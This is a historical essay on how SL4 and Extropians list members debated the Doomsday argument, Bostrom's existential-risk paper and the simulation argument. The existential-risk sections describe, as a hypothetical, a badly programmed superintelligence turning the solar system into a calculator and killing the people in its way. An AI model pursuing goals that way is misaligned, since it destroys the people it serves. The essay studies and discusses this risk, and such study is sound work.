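# Existential risk, the Doomsday argument and the simulation argument on the SL4 mailing list

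## The SL4 list and the Doomsday argument, 1997 to 2000

SL4 was an Internet mailing list about the Singularity, the creation of intelligence greater than human. Its members held that nobody could predict further change after that point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on artificial intelligence, founded the list. By 12 March 2000 it was running on the hosting service OneList, where Greg A, the head of a small software company, answered a message of that date about a *Washington Post* article. The name stands for "shock level four", the top level of Yudkowsky's scale of how radical a future a person can discuss calmly. The Foresight Institute explained in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* that readers could find their own level because everything below it seems boring and everything above it looks flaky.

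Many of SL4's members came from the Extropians list, an older mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Yudkowsky had already tried to improve on that list with a Singularitarian list in April 1999. Its description, *LIST: Singularitarians*, lists three repeated complaints about the Extropians: too little talk of what to do now, nobody present with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) told the Extropians list on 8 February 2002 that SL4 was a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one, with moderation and a preference for advanced topics over the basics.

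Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosophy student at the London School of Economics, posted regularly to the Extropians list. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the British philosopher David Pearce. His doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), concerned observation selection effects, the biases that arise because nobody can gather evidence where there are no observers. The Doomsday argument, existential risk and the simulation argument, three of his early subjects, bear on what SL4's members feared and hoped for. It is hard to establish how far his work on them shaped how SL4's members saw the danger from AI, partly because so much of the surviving debate took place on the Extropians list. The main exchanges about the Doomsday argument were over before SL4 existed.

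### From two urns to the human race

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the Doomsday argument in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it, most fully in his book *The End of the World* (1996). Extropians had already discussed it briefly when Bostrom (1997) brought it back to the list on 13 July 1997 in *The Doomsday argument*. He called it a "potential refutation of the core of the transhumanist world-view". Transhumanists hoped for a vast future population spread through space, but the larger that population, the more surprising it is to find oneself living before nearly all of it.

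Bostrom began with an example of two urns, one holding ten balls and the other a million, with the balls in each numbered from 1 upwards. You do not know which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that number was one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million. If both possibilities were equally likely before the draw, Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) gives a probability of 0.99999 that the urn holds ten balls.

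In the Doomsday argument, people take the place of the balls and birth order takes the place of the numbers. About sixty billion humans were born before you. That rank is much more likely if only 100 billion people will ever live than if many trillions will, so considering it should make you think an early end to humanity more probable than you did before.

Extending the argument from balls to people requires a premise, because people aren't drawn from an urn. Bostrom later named this premise the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). It holds that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some set, called your reference class. If that set is all humans who will ever live, the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by their total number.

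Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, worked an example that shows the size of the effect. Suppose there are only two possibilities, 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion. After thinking about wars, asteroids and so on, you give the smaller total ("early doom") a probability of 0.05 and the larger 0.95. Then you take into account that you are the 60 billionth human:

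P(early doom, given your rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 0.98

The risk of early doom has risen from one in twenty to near certainty. The exact figure of 60 billion does not affect this result, because any rank that both hypotheses allow multiplies the odds of early doom by 1,000, the ratio of the two totals.

That factor also determines how much reducing the dangers would help. The science-fiction writer Damien Broderick pointed out on the Extropians list that Leslie's account still lets us change the odds this way. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: The Doomsday argument*, agreed on 16 July that preventing nuclear war would lower the starting probability of doom, but doubted that even very good starting odds would stop doom from being almost certain. On Monton's figures, cutting the initial risk from 5% to 0.1% still leaves the chance of early doom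 at about one in two after the update. If the alternatives are an early end at 100 billion people and a galactic future of a billion billion, the factor is ten million, and the initial risk would have to fall to about one in ten million to reach even odds.

A rival version, which the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in *Nature* in 1993, uses time instead of birth rank. If we observe humanity at a random moment of its span, there is a 95% chance that we are in the middle 95% of it. Gott inferred a future of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years from humanity's past of 200,000 years. The debate on the lists mostly concerned the Carter-Leslie version.

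### The premise that cancels the shift

The philosopher Dennis Dieks proposed in 1992 what became the most discussed way to avoid the Doomsday argument's conclusion. It rests on the premise that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, which Bostrom named the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, set out in two lines of algebra how SIA cancels the Doomsday argument's effect. Applying SIA multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the number of people who would exist if it were true. Taking account of your birth rank then divides by the same number, which leaves the original prior probabilities.

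| | Early doom (200 billion) | Late doom (200 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| After birth rank, SSA alone | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| With SIA, before birth rank | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| With SIA, after birth rank | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The central disagreement is over whether the extra multiplication is justified, and Olum isolated it with a thought experiment that Leslie and Bostrom had also used. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom start from even odds, note that on tails only one person in a hundred would have a room number that low, and arrive at a probability of 0.99 for heads. Olum starts from 0.99 for tails, because tails would create a thousand people and heads only ten, and the low room number then brings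 him back to one half.

All three agree that if God creates both sets of rooms, you should think you are much more likely to be in the large set before you look at your room number, and equally likely to be in either set once you see that the number is 10 or lower. So they disagree about whether merely possible people count in the same way as actual ones. Olum compared the choice to two ways of recruiting for an experiment. Your being there is evidence that the experimenter needed many subjects if she picked them at random from a large pool, but not if she had decided to include you whatever happened. Olum thought that existence is more like being picked at random, since nothing guaranteed that you in particular would be born.

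### Bostrom and Hanson, August 1998

The longest Extropians debate on the Doomsday argument came a year after Bostrom's announcement. One member, Hal F., said he kept finding refutations and then losing faith in them. Another member posted an attempted refutation on 24 August, *Once more with the Doomsday Argument* (Crocker, 1998), which started from a definition of probability as relative frequency and invited the others to find flaws in it.

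The most persistent critic was the economist Robin Hanson, then at Berkeley. On 14 August, after spending 24 hours on Leslie's book and Bostrom's paper, Hanson told the Extropians list that the argument, even if valid, would suggest "change" and not necessarily "doom" (*Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, Hanson 1998). Creatures like us might stop appearing because our descendants had become something else. A message in the August 1998 Extropians thread on Leslie's *The End of the World* describes the same idea as a possible "loophole for the transhumanist": if posthumans differ fundamentally from us, they may fall outside our reference class, and we could then infer nothing about their numbers from our being early.

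Hanson posted his full case, *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998), on his website on 27 August. His first objection was that we know too much about our position to treat ourselves as random humans. Suppose population grows exponentially until it hits some limit, and before looking at the world you think every power of ten from 1 to 10²⁰ is equally likely to be that limit. Learning that the population is about 10¹⁰ rules out the lower half of the range and leaves the remaining powers of ten equally likely, so the median forecast is growth by a further factor of 100,000.

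Defenders of the argument reply that you should imagine having amnesia about your place in history. Learning that the population so far is small would then be evidence for an early end, since a large population would have ruled an early end out. Hanson answered that having amnesia is itself informative. In his example, a touring musician wakes in a hotel room unable to remember who he is. Only a quarter of musicians have lasting careers, but those who do spend three times as many nights in hotels, so he should put his chance of a lasting career at one half. By the same reasoning, somebody who has forgotten everything except that he exists should expect a large human population, and learning his true date only cancels that optimism. In the August 1998 Extropians thread *Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, Bostrom rejected this extension because you can forget your birth date but not that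 you exist. In another Extropians thread that month, *Doomsday Example*, he conceded that the amnesia test gradually breaks down as the supposed forgetting grows more extreme, and that this is the source of the reference class problem.

Hanson wanted to put the dispute in the standard form of decision theory, in which you list the possible states of the world, give each a prior probability, and rule out those that contradict your observations. He built four toy universes, each with twenty slots of space and time holding rocks, monkeys, humans or posthumans. In the first, humans never evolve. In the second, a single human appears and the species dies out at once. The third contains three humans, and the fourth contains seven humans and posthumans in total. A human who knows only that she lives at the third moment can rule out the universe without humans, and gives the quick extinction a probability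 of one third.

Hanson showed that getting a doomsday result requires splitting each universe's prior equally among the members of the reference class inside it. The lone human then gets all of her universe's prior, while the human at the same moment in the most populous universe gets a seventh of hers. The probability of quick extinction rises to about 68% (Hanson printed 72%, but his own fractions give the lower figure). Counting only humans as members gives 60%, and including monkeys gives 32%. Hanson saw no principle for choosing among these classes, and suspected that only a picture of souls queuing for bodies could justify the splitting. He proposed instead that "I" could occupy any slot, rocks included, with equal probability, which returns the probability of quick extinction to one third.

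In *Doomsday Example*, Bostrom objected to Hanson's scheme because he could make no sense of being a rock. In a world with one apple and one pear, the scheme requires a fact about whether you are the apple and I am the pear, which Bostrom considered metaphysics of the worst sort. He also tried a reductio in which universes of type A contain ten humans and an enormous number of stones, while universes of type B contain just ten humans. If you might have been any object, finding yourself human is nearly conclusive evidence for type B, which he thought absurd. On 28 August Hanson (1998) replied on the Extropians list, in *Re: Doomsday Example*, that Bostrom had confused priors over universes with priors over slots. If every slot has the same weight, the ten human slots in A exactly balance the ten in B.

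Hanson's reply works, but it has a drawback that doesn't show in his toy universes because they are all the same size. Giving every slot equal weight makes a universe with more slots more probable from the start, which is SIA extended to include stones. Hanson admitted that his scheme has trouble with universes of varying size, and that it seems to make an infinite universe certain if it has any chance at all. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Doomsday Example*, pressed that point against Dieks on the Extropians list the same day. He argued that most people had never believed they could settle the size of the universe by reasoning alone, so they did not share the prior that Dieks relied on.

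In *Re: Doomsday Closing Argument* (1998), sent to the Extropians list on 31 August, Bostrom assessed the two parts of Hanson's position separately. He thought SIA was consistent but implausible, and did not rule it out. He thought including objects in the reference class was incoherent, and also asked whether the bacteria in your body are separate members or only parts of you. He denied that the Doomsday argument shows doom to be near, but said it places "interesting constraints" on which views of the future are tenable. Early extinction satisfies those constraints, but other futures might too, some of them perhaps compatible with transhumanist hopes. This position is much milder than his remark in July 1997 that doom might be almost certain whatever we do. Because he left open what belongs in the reference class, and therefore which futures the constraints exclude, it also gives readers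 little to act on.

### Yudkowsky's objections, March 1999

Yudkowsky came to the Doomsday argument indirectly, through an Extropians thread called "reasoning under computational limitations". Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had proposed the electronic currency b-money the year before, opened the thread on 27 March 1999. In one of its puzzles, eleven people hold the correct digit and nine people hold nine different wrong ones. Yudkowsky concluded that your own digit is probably right. Bostrom asked whether he realised that this was the reasoning behind the Doomsday argument, and whether he accepted that argument too.

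Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, replied "Nope" on 28 March and raised several objections to the Doomsday argument. He said it fails if the population grows without end, and if an infinite population is compatible with our being here now, he did not see why a finite one should be less so. He also objected that every earlier generation that used the argument would have been wrong. He accepted that if you know how common each kind of observer is, you may treat yourself as any one of them, but he doubted that you can infer how common your kind is from what you are. Halfway through, he wrote that he did not know whether he accepted the argument. He ended with a partly serious joke that his life was so improbable that, by the same reasoning, he ought to conclude he was a computer simulation or a character in a book. Since he still tentatively thought the world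 was real, he had to reject the Doomsday argument as well.

Bostrom (1999) answered the objections on the Extropians list the next day, in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*. He granted that the infinite case is hard but said that this does not settle the finite one. To the objection that the argument has a poor record, he replied that nobody using it predicts that their own generation will be the last, only that they have underestimated the risk that few generations will follow. He agreed that the first humans would have reached the wrong conclusion with it, but said this was because their position was untypical, and a probabilistic method can be expected to fail in untypical cases. He proposed instead to judge the argument by whether more people would be right if everyone who ever lives applied it than if nobody did.

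If every human who ever lives says "I am not among the first 5%", 95% of them are right, however long the species lasts. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint about past generations. It does not affect the self-indication assumption (SIA), because the calculation counts people within a single history, while Olum's point is about how to weigh possible histories against each other.

Bostrom also corrected Yudkowsky's view of what the reasoning justified. Suppose you give 50% credence to everyone having the same digit, though you don't know which, and 50% to the ten digits being equally common. Drawing a 7 wouldn't change those credences, because its probability is one in ten under either hypothesis. If the first hypothesis had specified the digit 7 in advance, drawing it would raise your credence in that hypothesis from 50% to about 91%. You could conclude that you are a simulation only if simulated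 people greatly outnumbered flesh-and-blood people and belonged to the same reference class. Characters in books do not count because they observe nothing.

Dai and Bostrom continued the thread into April, by which time it was about SIA. In a passage that Dai (1999) quoted on the Extropians list on 3 April, in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, Bostrom wrote that an exact cancellation requires ten times the people to mean ten times the probability, so anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many people must become certain that there are. Dai's own version of SIA attached a "measure", or weight, to each observer. In an Extropians message of 7 April 1999, Dai added that no one can be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers, because no uniform probability distribution exists over an infinite set of separate items.

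### Where Bostrom settled

Bostrom gave his considered view in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the book that grew out of his thesis. Its sixth chapter, *The Doomsday Argument*, makes the result conditional on the "universal" reference class, which includes all observers, so anyone with grounds for a narrower class need not accept the conclusion. In *The Doomsday Argument*, an Anthropic Preprint Archive bibliography he annotated, Bostrom called the argument inconclusive and said he did not think it valid.

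He reached that verdict without SIA, which he opposed with a thought experiment. In 2100, physicists are evenly divided between two theories. On one, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers; on the other, it contains a trillion times as many. They are about to run a decisive experiment when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because his own existence makes the larger universe a trillion times more probable. Olum accepted this conclusion, though he suggested that theories proposing larger universes might deserve less initial credence. Monton thought the philosopher's position completely unreasonable, yet tried to keep SIA. He claimed that the Doomsday shift doesn't require knowing one's birth rank, and that any trait will do if both hypotheses agree on how many people have it. One such trait is being alone at 323 Main Street, Lexington, Kentucky, for a particular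 minute of April 2002. The physicists could then apply the Doomsday shift too, and it would cancel the shift from SIA.

Bostrom replied in the bibliography that everyone originates from some region, so on Monton's reasoning everyone would have grounds to favour the smaller universe whatever they observed. His reply seems right, because a low birth rank can count in favour of early doom since a rank above 200 billion would have refuted it, but no region of origin could have counted in favour of the larger universe.

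The dispute over the Doomsday argument is still open. In the undated draft *A Meta-Doomsday Argument*, Turchin counted hundreds of publications on the argument and remained uncertain whether it is valid. In *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument*, Gwern (2025), half in jest, applied Gott's rule to the argument's 44 mentions on the web forum LessWrong since 2009 and predicted that they would stop around 2041.

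### Doomsday on SL4

No SL4 message about the Doomsday argument has surfaced. The closest thing to evidence is the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, which lists threads that Dai started on several mailing lists. His SL4 titles run from "supergoal stability" in May 2002 to "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers" in September 2008, and none mentions doomsday, the self-sampling assumption or the self-indication assumption (SIA). Dai was already posting to SL4 when he argued that "self-sampling assumption is incorrect" on 14 June 2002, but he sent that message to the Extropians list and to everything-list, which he had started in 1998. He sent "SIA and the presumptuous philosopher" to everything-list that August.

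The catalogue leaves out replies in threads that other people began, so the argument may well have come up on SL4 in passing. But Dai, the SL4 contributor with perhaps the strongest interest in these puzzles, discussed them elsewhere, and discussion continued on the Extropians list after SL4 opened. Finney (2003) discussed a cosmic version there on 23 April 2003, in *Re: Doomsday vs Diaspora*. Mitchell Porter had expressed this version as an inequality, in which doomed civilizations must outnumber spacefaring ones by at least the ratio of a typical spacefaring population to a typical doomed one for the argument to hold across the universe.

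## Existential risk enters the discussion, 2001 and 2002

The Doomsday argument gives a probability of early extinction without specifying a cause. In April 2001 Bostrom, by then at Yale, gave a talk on the possible causes at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2001) told the Extropians list on 12 May that a "presentable version" of his paper on the subject was online. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he also asked the Foresight Institute's readers for comments and wondered whether it could become a white paper for the institute. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the paper in March 2002.

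On 30 April 2001, before the paper had reached the Extropians list, Yudkowsky wrote there of planetary risks, "what Nick Bostrom calls 'existential' risks", and asked whether the paper was out yet.

No SL4 message from 2001 or 2002 about the paper has surfaced. The earliest message to surface that uses the term "existential risk" is Emerson (2004), a bulletin of 18 May 2004 in *The SIAI Voice*, from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked. The term very probably appeared on the list sooner, since the list's founder was using it elsewhere three years earlier.

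There is also no sign that SL4 named existential risk among its subjects. The *Timeline of the rationality community*, which dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000, says the list was about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, but this is a later writer's wording. The phrase does not appear in Yudkowsky's February 2002 account of the list or on the SL4 chat page of late 2004. Yudkowsky was still crediting the term to Bostrom in April 2001, so it is unlikely to have been in any description the list started with.

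### Global and terminal

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would suffer). Three degrees of scope and two of intensity give six kinds of risk.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of your car | Your death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

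A terminal risk would kill its victims or leave them permanently unable to live the kind of life they aspire to. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning that the disaster would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A stable world government that permanently stopped technological progress would qualify even if nobody died, but a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would not, because humanity could recover from it.

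Bostrom meant risk in the subjective sense. Before the first atomic explosion there was some concern that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but since nobody could be sure at the time, he counted the explosion as the first man-made existential risk.

Bostrom argued that existential risks require precautions based on foresight, because the first failure would be permanent. People usually manage danger by seeing what goes wrong, limiting the damage and learning from it, which cannot work in that case. Human instincts and institutions developed in response to wars, epidemics and accidents that the species survived, and may be poorly suited to anything larger. Safety from existential risk is also a global public good that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so markets and individual countries tend to provide too little. Bostrom complained that there was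 more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. One class, the bang, is a sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that ends intelligent life. He listed eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion. First came deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, the engineering of machines with atomic precision. Self-replicating robots the size of bacteria could eat the biosphere, and they looked considerably easier to build than a defence against them. Nuclear war came second.

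The third entry was that we are living in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. Bostrom was then circulating his simulation argument as a working paper, and he thought it made this possibility significantly probable. Our own actions might prompt a shutdown, or the cause might have nothing to do with us. He admitted that the entry might look frivolous next to nuclear war, but thought it would be dishonest to leave it out unless somebody refuted the argument.

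The fourth risk was a badly programmed superintelligence. Its makers might mistakenly promote a subgoal (a means to something else) to a supergoal (something the machine pursues for its own sake). In Bostrom's example, they ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine could do this without any hostility, because more matter gives it more computing power and none of its goals protect the people made of that matter.

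This entry fits its class awkwardly because the machine is intelligent and comes from Earth, so if it survives, Earth-originating intelligent life has not literally gone extinct. The outcome is a disaster because everything else that life could have become is lost. That is closer to a shriek, Bostrom's term for a future in which some form of posthumanity arrives but achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. By posthumanity he meant a society of beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than ours. He also listed flawed superintelligence among the shrieks. Another example was an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer, that makes itself smarter until it can impose its own preferences on everyone else.

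In a crunch, human life goes on but never reaches posthumanity. Civilization might collapse, for example, after using up the easily mined coal, oil and minerals that a second industrial revolution would need. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs.

A whimper is the gradual loss of what we value after a posthuman civilization has arisen. Digital minds could reproduce almost instantly, so they would evolve quickly. Those that spent resources on unproductive "hobbies" would lose ground to those that did not, and the activities that won out might not involve consciousness. A society that protected its hobbyists would lose to societies that didn't. Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. The superintelligence closely resembles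 Yudkowsky's Sysop, which would run the physical infrastructure and protect every citizen's rights.

Bostrom left open whether a desirable future has to include the people now alive, a question that matters a great deal for how fast to proceed. If it does, a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would come too late for nearly all of them and would count as a shriek. On that view, the 150,000 deaths each day are already part of a possible existential disaster. The charter of Yudkowsky's 1999 Singularitarian list, *LIST*, included the aim of reaching the Singularity "as fast as possible". That aim is much easier to defend on this view than on one that counts only the size and quality of the eventual civilization.

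### At least one chance in four

Bostrom proposed directly estimating the chance of reaching a posthuman world by giving each disaster a probability and subtracting the sum from one. This works only if the disasters are mutually exclusive. Two independent risks of 50% each would add up to 100%, though the chance of escaping both is 25%. Counting only the disaster that strikes first solves this problem. Estimating the individual probabilities is harder, because they depend on guesses about questions such as whether superintelligence will arrive before advanced nanotechnology.

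Bostrom therefore looked for indirect evidence that did not rely on such guesses. One source was the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. At least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilization that visibly colonizes space must be extremely improbable. Hanson had named this step the Great Filter. It may lie behind us, in the origin of the first self-replicating molecules or of complex cells, but if it doesn't, it lies ahead. Finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy. Because several steps in our biological past are plausible filters, Bostrom thought we could not yet learn much from the paradox.

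He also warned against taking comfort from humanity's survival so far. Even if life dies out on the vast majority of Earth-like planets before intelligence evolves, all observers will find themselves on planets where it survived. They would therefore see a record of survival whether Earth-like planets are safe or dangerous.

The Doomsday argument did not raise Bostrom's estimate, since he thought some of the conditions for applying it do not hold in our case. He gave more weight to the simulation argument. He argued that anyone who denies that we live in a simulation must accept that either we will almost certainly never reach the posthuman stage or almost no posthuman civilization contains individuals who run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors. He considered this conclusion pessimistic because it rules out many futures transhumanists hoped for.

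Bostrom thought it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no calculation. The figure covers all four classes of disaster, not only extinction, and has no time limit. He thought even a probability of about 1% would justify very serious attention, given the stakes.

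### Maxipok

Giving up technology would not avoid existential disaster as Bostrom defined it, because a permanent halt to technological progress is itself a crunch. He proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. This differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst case of every action is extinction, because the vacuum of space might already have collapsed in a remote galaxy, with the destruction spreading towards us. Under maximin we should therefore choose whatever is best if extinction is coming, which Bostrom said means we should all start partying.

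In technology policy he recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He doubted that any ban on a commercially valuable technology could prevent every breach, and with self-replicating robots a single breach could be fatal. Governments and researchers have more influence over the order in which technologies arrive. He wanted vaccines to come before engineered viruses, and defences against nanotechnology to come before its offensive uses became widely available.

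The main objection to maxipok is that it could justify almost anything. *AI Ideology III* (Jenny, 2024) quotes a general form of this complaint about extinction narratives, that "almost everything is worth sacrificing to avoid it". Taken literally, maxipok ranks a tiny reduction in existential risk above any benefit that leaves the risk unchanged, and it permits any harm short of existential disaster.

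Bostrom argued that one extreme measure, using force against a state that had attacked nobody, could be justified. In his example, a laboratory has built a nanotechnological assembler, other laboratories are close behind, and dangerous replicators will be easier to make than defences. Most nations agree to strict controls, but some refuse. He argued that the nations that agreed should try persuasion and pressure first, and then use force if they failed. The force should be no greater than necessary, and compensation for the target country's people might be appropriate. He called acting in such a case a responsibility that nobody may abandon.

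Bostrom defended maxipok by calling it "at best" a rule of thumb, because preventing terminal global disaster is not the only moral objective. That leaves room for exceptions, but he did not explain how to weigh another objective against a loss he considered enormous. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later stated more definitely whom the rule is for, presenting maxipok as a guide to action "for utilitarian concerns". Someone who believes in rights that no good consequence can override may therefore reject the extreme measures while still wanting to reduce the risk. For a utilitarian, the objection still applies, except where an extreme measure would itself make disaster more likely.

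### Friendly AI before nanotechnology

Yudkowsky had made that last point about bans in a message of 30 April 2001, replying to Eugene Leitl. Leitl, an Extropian, thought it monumentally unwise to build powerful AIs with agendas of their own and wanted everyone to "hold the horses until we're ready". He had cited the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had proposed in *Wired* the year before that humanity give up its most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky answered with invented figures. In his example, a ban has a 1% chance of removing all existential risk and a 99% chance of leaving a risk of 60%, because rogue groups then build the technology in secret. The total risk is 0.99 × 60%, or about 59%, compared with 20% for going ahead openly. Anyone who cannot tolerate any existential risk will choose the ban and make disaster about three times as likely.

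This is the reasoning behind maxipok, since going ahead gives an 80% chance of an okay outcome and the ban gives about 41%. The comparison depends on these figures, though, and Leitl could have replied that waiting until a design is demonstrably safe might reduce the 20% risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky asked him for such an argument, as detailed as Yudkowsky's own case that delay increases the danger.

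In the same message, Yudkowsky argued that Friendly AI, his term for a self-improving AI designed to be and remain benevolent, should be developed before nanotechnology. He thought success with Friendly AI would improve the chances of surviving nanotechnology more than surviving nanotechnology would improve the chances of success with Friendly AI. Bostrom made the same comparison in his paper. He wrote that the dangers of superintelligence would have to be faced eventually, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which nanotechnological attack outpaces defence. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, he wrote, except that it might allow uploading to come first.

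It is unclear from the dates who had this idea first. Yudkowsky sent his message after Bostrom's April talk but before the paper's release on 12 May. He linked to a comparison of technologies in a longer work on Friendly AI that was already online, and the published paper cites that work as *Friendly AI 0.9*. But Bostrom revised the paper after May 2001 (a footnote mentions the 11 September attacks), so he may have added the citation later. He also cited the work for other points, namely how a superintelligence might acquire bad goals and how a friendly one might serve as a singleton.

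The account of bad goals is the clearest case of Yudkowsky influencing Bostrom. Yudkowsky was already using the word "supergoal" on the Extropians list in September 2000, when he wrote that an AI would have the supergoal of being friendly to humans only "because the programming team put it there". In October 2000 he told the Extropians that he and the AI developer Ben Goertzel had discussed Friendly AI on SL4. Goertzel expected an AI's intelligence to grow slowly within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that an AI's design should allow for one.

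Bostrom recognized independently of Yudkowsky that AI could be lethal. On 27 March 1999, in an Extropians thread about Yudkowsky's plans, Billy Brown wrote that he could not see a superintelligence caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not and said that if a superintelligence were even slightly better off with our atoms, we could all be dead unless we had made sure that it was ethical. His example of the solar system turned into a calculator makes the same point, so what he drew from Yudkowsky was probably the analysis of how goals go wrong.

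The Singularity Institute adopted Bostrom's term "existential risk" and recommended his paper. The people Bostrom thanked for comments included Hanson, Leslie, Olum and Brian Atkins of the institute. On 25 February 2002 Hal Finney told the Extropians list that he did not know how to rank biotechnology, nanotechnology and runaway AI as threats to human survival. Atkins referred him to Bostrom's paper as "one of the more definitive works in this area".

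Bostrom and the institute still differed in emphasis. He ranked AI fourth among the bangs, behind the shutdown of a simulation, and wanted support for asteroid surveys, epidemic monitoring and independent review of risky physics experiments, while the institute concentrated on AI. In the 2004 bulletin that Emerson sent to SL4, the institute promised not to start any project with "a major potential for existential risk" until it had proof that the net result would be good for all humanity. This condition was stricter than Yudkowsky's 2001 argument, which would have allowed a dangerous project if the alternatives were worse.

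## The simulation argument on the lists, 1999 to 2007

In March 1999, Yudkowsky joked that his improbable life ought to convince him he was a computer simulation. He took the idea more seriously in an Extropians thread of 6 September 1999. In *Is this world a computer simulation?*, Yudkowsky (1999) considered it settled that a perfect simulation is real. He cared more about whether its makers would interfere, especially once humans neared the Singularity and tried to break out or used extreme amounts of computing power.

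Half an hour later Yudkowsky sent the Extropians a counting argument. Computers built with nanotechnology would be so efficient that the vast majority of mortal life would take place inside them. Even if only one superintelligence in a million had goals that led it to simulate pre-Singularity civilizations, its simulations would vastly outnumber the real ones. He doubted that he, or almost anyone else on the list, would allow so much suffering and death if they could end it. He imagined the simulators as AIs that had gone wrong. Their makers had given them something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the laws had proved unstable, and the AIs had come to "value" mortal existence by copying it endlessly.

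Yudkowsky then set the conclusion aside because he trusted his intuition that this universe was real down to its quarks. As Bostrom's version of the argument makes explicit, anyone who accepts the counting and still believes that our world is the original must think either that almost no civilizations reach superintelligence or that almost none of those that do run such simulations. Yudkowsky didn't say which he believed.

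### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom recalled in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that he had tried a rough version of the argument on colleagues at conferences for a couple of years before he saw how to make it rigorous, one evening at Yale. The Extropians were already arguing about it in March 2001, after a privately circulated version had prompted Hanson to write an essay on how to live in a simulation. Bostrom announced the finished paper to the Extropians list on 1 December 2001 in *New website* (2001), and mentioned that members had already discussed a "leaked" version.

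The text they could read that month, Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001), was directed at what he called a "transhumanist dogma", the belief in a significant chance that we will one day become posthumans who run ancestor-simulations. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of a civilization's own forebears, detailed enough for the people in it to be conscious. By the posthuman stage he meant the point at which a civilization has most of the technology that physical law allows. The *Philosophical Quarterly* published the paper in 2003 with "belief" in place of "dogma". In that version Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these statements is true:

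- Almost no civilizations at our level survive to the posthuman stage.
- Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

He took one premise from the philosophy of mind, substrate-independence, which holds that consciousness does not require a biological brain. The argument depends only on a weak form of this premise, which is that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computational structure of a human brain in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses.

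Bostrom then estimated that a human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Multiplying this by 100 billion people, 50 years each and 30 million seconds a year gives roughly 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations for the whole mental history of humanity (Bostrom printed figures ten times lower). A computer with the mass of a large planet, using designs already known to be possible, could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate that history in at most about 15 millionths of a second. Simulating the surroundings would add little computation, because the simulators could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked. If anyone noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

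The rest is arithmetic. Let f be the share of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, and N the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of those runs. For every original history there are then, on average, fN simulated ones, and the share of people who are simulated is

fN ÷ (fN + 1)

On 15 March 2001 Steve Nichols challenged Bostrom on the Extropians list to say what numbers he meant by "negligible" and "approaching one". Bostrom did not think choosing somewhat arbitrary values would help, but suggested 1% and 99%. If fN is about 0.01, 1% of people are simulated, and if fN is 99, 99% are.

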